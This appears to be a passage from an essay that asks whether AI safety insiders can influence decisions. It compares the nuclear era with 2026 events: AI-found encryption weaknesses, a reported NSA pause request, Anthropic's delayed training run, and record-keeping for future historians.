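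Belfield's second example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, believed that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A secret 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. Belfield blames the experts for accelerating the American build-up by around five years. Their access to highly classified information had made them more confident in their mistake. He fears that AI safety researchers could likewise help their government to race against a rival that is not in fact competing.

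The argument about the atomic bomb holds only if the United States would not have built it so quickly without the scientists' support. That is plausible for the scientists as a group, because Roosevelt's government did little about uranium until Bush and the British gave it a credible plan. It is much weaker evidence of what difference one physicist would have made by not joining. Ord also defends the scientists' reasoning, since a German bomb was a serious possibility given what was known at the time.

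When someone turns down a job, another person usually takes it. If the replacement is an equally good engineer, the refusal hardly slows the work, which partly answers Belfield. But the same reasoning limits the good an insider can do to the difference between their advice and what their replacement would have said. This difference is largest in posts that would otherwise go to someone who cared little about safety.

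Scientists who dissent can be punished or silenced. Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and Roy Woodruff's director stopped him from correcting Teller. Outsiders faced risks too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard over an open letter to Stalin, and that the FBI collected more than 1,500 pages on Einstein. But insiders also have access to lose, and they may keep quiet to save it for a more important argument, which may never come.

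The case for advising from inside therefore depends largely on the job. Someone who drafts policy options or tests models for dangerous abilities does little to speed up AI, and may be useful even if they are unlikely to change a decision. A researcher who makes models more capable contributes to the race regularly but only occasionally has a chance to influence it. The nuclear record is much less encouraging for that researcher, unless they have unusual access to decision-makers.

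### Where the comparison breaks down

In the 1940s the American government owned the bomb project and controlled who worked on it. Private companies now do most of the work on AI, and their executives decide many questions that once went to presidents, such as when to start or stop a project. An AI researcher may be able to raise a concern with one of these executives over lunch. But the executive also has to consider investors and competitors, and the researcher may own shares in the company.

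AI offers few decisions as clear as Truman's choice of whether to pursue the Super, because the same model can write software, teach children and help to plan a military operation. An adviser might stop one use and see officials approve another the next week. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which the value of AI would do the same. PSAC's members could tell Eisenhower that he had enough weapons, but it is hard to imagine an AI adviser telling a president or chief executive that their AI is capable enough.

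AI researchers can often publish, resign or join another company, which Manhattan Project scientists had much less freedom to do. Joseph Rotblat was the only one to resign over the project's purpose, and officials pressed him to keep his reasons secret, so his departure created no public pressure. Resignations are a greater threat today to a company that is short of skilled researchers, especially if the people leaving explain why. But those who move to a competitor may continue the same work there. Researchers' freedom to publish can also shrink quickly once a discovery affects national security.

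### The encryption discoveries of 2026

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when (Anthropic 2026).

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. It issued a public warning on 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected.

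Fairly good evidence suggests that the companies influenced the timing of this warning. Officials heard the companies' news first and then moved faster. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three federal agencies cited discoveries by American companies in a statement that day. Some warning would probably have come anyway, because the government already had standards for quantum-resistant encryption and wanted people to adopt them. The public statements are also weak evidence by themselves because, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the administration coordinated what they said.

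It is much harder to tell whether any individual insider made a difference. No public evidence shows whether executives at both companies wanted to inform the government as soon as they heard, or whether someone had to talk them into it. In the first case, an employee who urged them to do so would only have been agreeing with them.

The NSA's reported request for a pause reverses the usual roles, because officials gave the advice and private companies had to decide. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times account based on unnamed sources. The agency reportedly asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement did not announce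 a pause.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing these accounts. Its denial is consistent with a narrower request, such as a pause in codebreaking research, which would barely affect the rest of the field. Historians will need the wording of whatever the NSA sent.

They will also need dates, but The Rupture Brief reports that the companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. If a company had already restricted the work when the NSA called, the request changed little. If the research was expanding and stopped the next day, the agency probably had a large influence.

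An earlier discovery is much easier to judge. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260". The advice was public, the response was quick, and no other cause seems likely. But no production system was affected, so Anthropic could publish without putting anyone at risk.

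Ord's warning about leaks also applies to the later discoveries. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027. If secrets leak as fast as they did from the atomic programmes, some could get out before then. Other organisations may take longer to switch. The companies defend their research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, but that depends partly on how well the companies keep their findings secret.

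### A delayed training run and disputed contracts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Safety-minded employees presumably welcomed the delay, but Amodei may have wanted it before anyone advised it, much as Eisenhower wanted a test ban before he had PSAC. A historian would also have to rule out ordinary causes, such as late chips or unfinished software, before crediting the employees' advice.

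Even if employees did persuade Amodei, the effect on the world may have been small. If other companies were nearly as advanced and kept working at full speed, a six-week delay at Anthropic might postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The delay could matter more if other companies copied it, or if Anthropic used the time to fix a serious problem.

AI companies and the US defence department have also disputed how the department may use AI models. These disputes should be easier to study, because contracts go through dated drafts. If the department refused a restriction in one draft and accepted it in the next, the correspondence may show why. But if a competitor then supplied the same service without the restriction, the first company may have changed only who did the work, so historians would need to see the competitors' contracts too.

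### What to write down now

Historians can argue in detail about the decisions of 1945 and 1950 because officials kept diaries, committees kept minutes, and the government eventually released many of these records. AI companies have no general duty to open their files to historians, and they may delete the messages in which employees made important decisions.

The most useful record would be the decision-maker's opinion before hearing the advice. An executive could write down how likely they are to release a model, then do so again after the safety team's briefing. A fall from 80 per cent to 30 would be far better evidence of the briefing's influence than a memoir thanking the team, provided the executive had not already discussed the release with them.

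Advisers should also record when they sent their advice, who read it and what they expected to happen without it. They should keep the advice that failed, and note what they left unsaid for fear of annoying someone. Otherwise the archives will again overrepresent people who spoke up and won.

For the encryption case, historians will need the dates of the discoveries, the NSA's request, each company's reply and any restrictions already in force. For Anthropic's delay, they will need the training schedule from before the decision and the reasons staff gave for changing it.

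A company can keep a memo confidential and still let outsiders verify it later. It can compute a hash of the memo, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text, and publish the hash immediately. When the company releases the memo years later, anyone can check that the same text existed when the hash was published. A dishonest company could still prepare several contradictory memos and release only the flattering one. An independent archive could prevent this by holding the complete set under seal until a fixed date.
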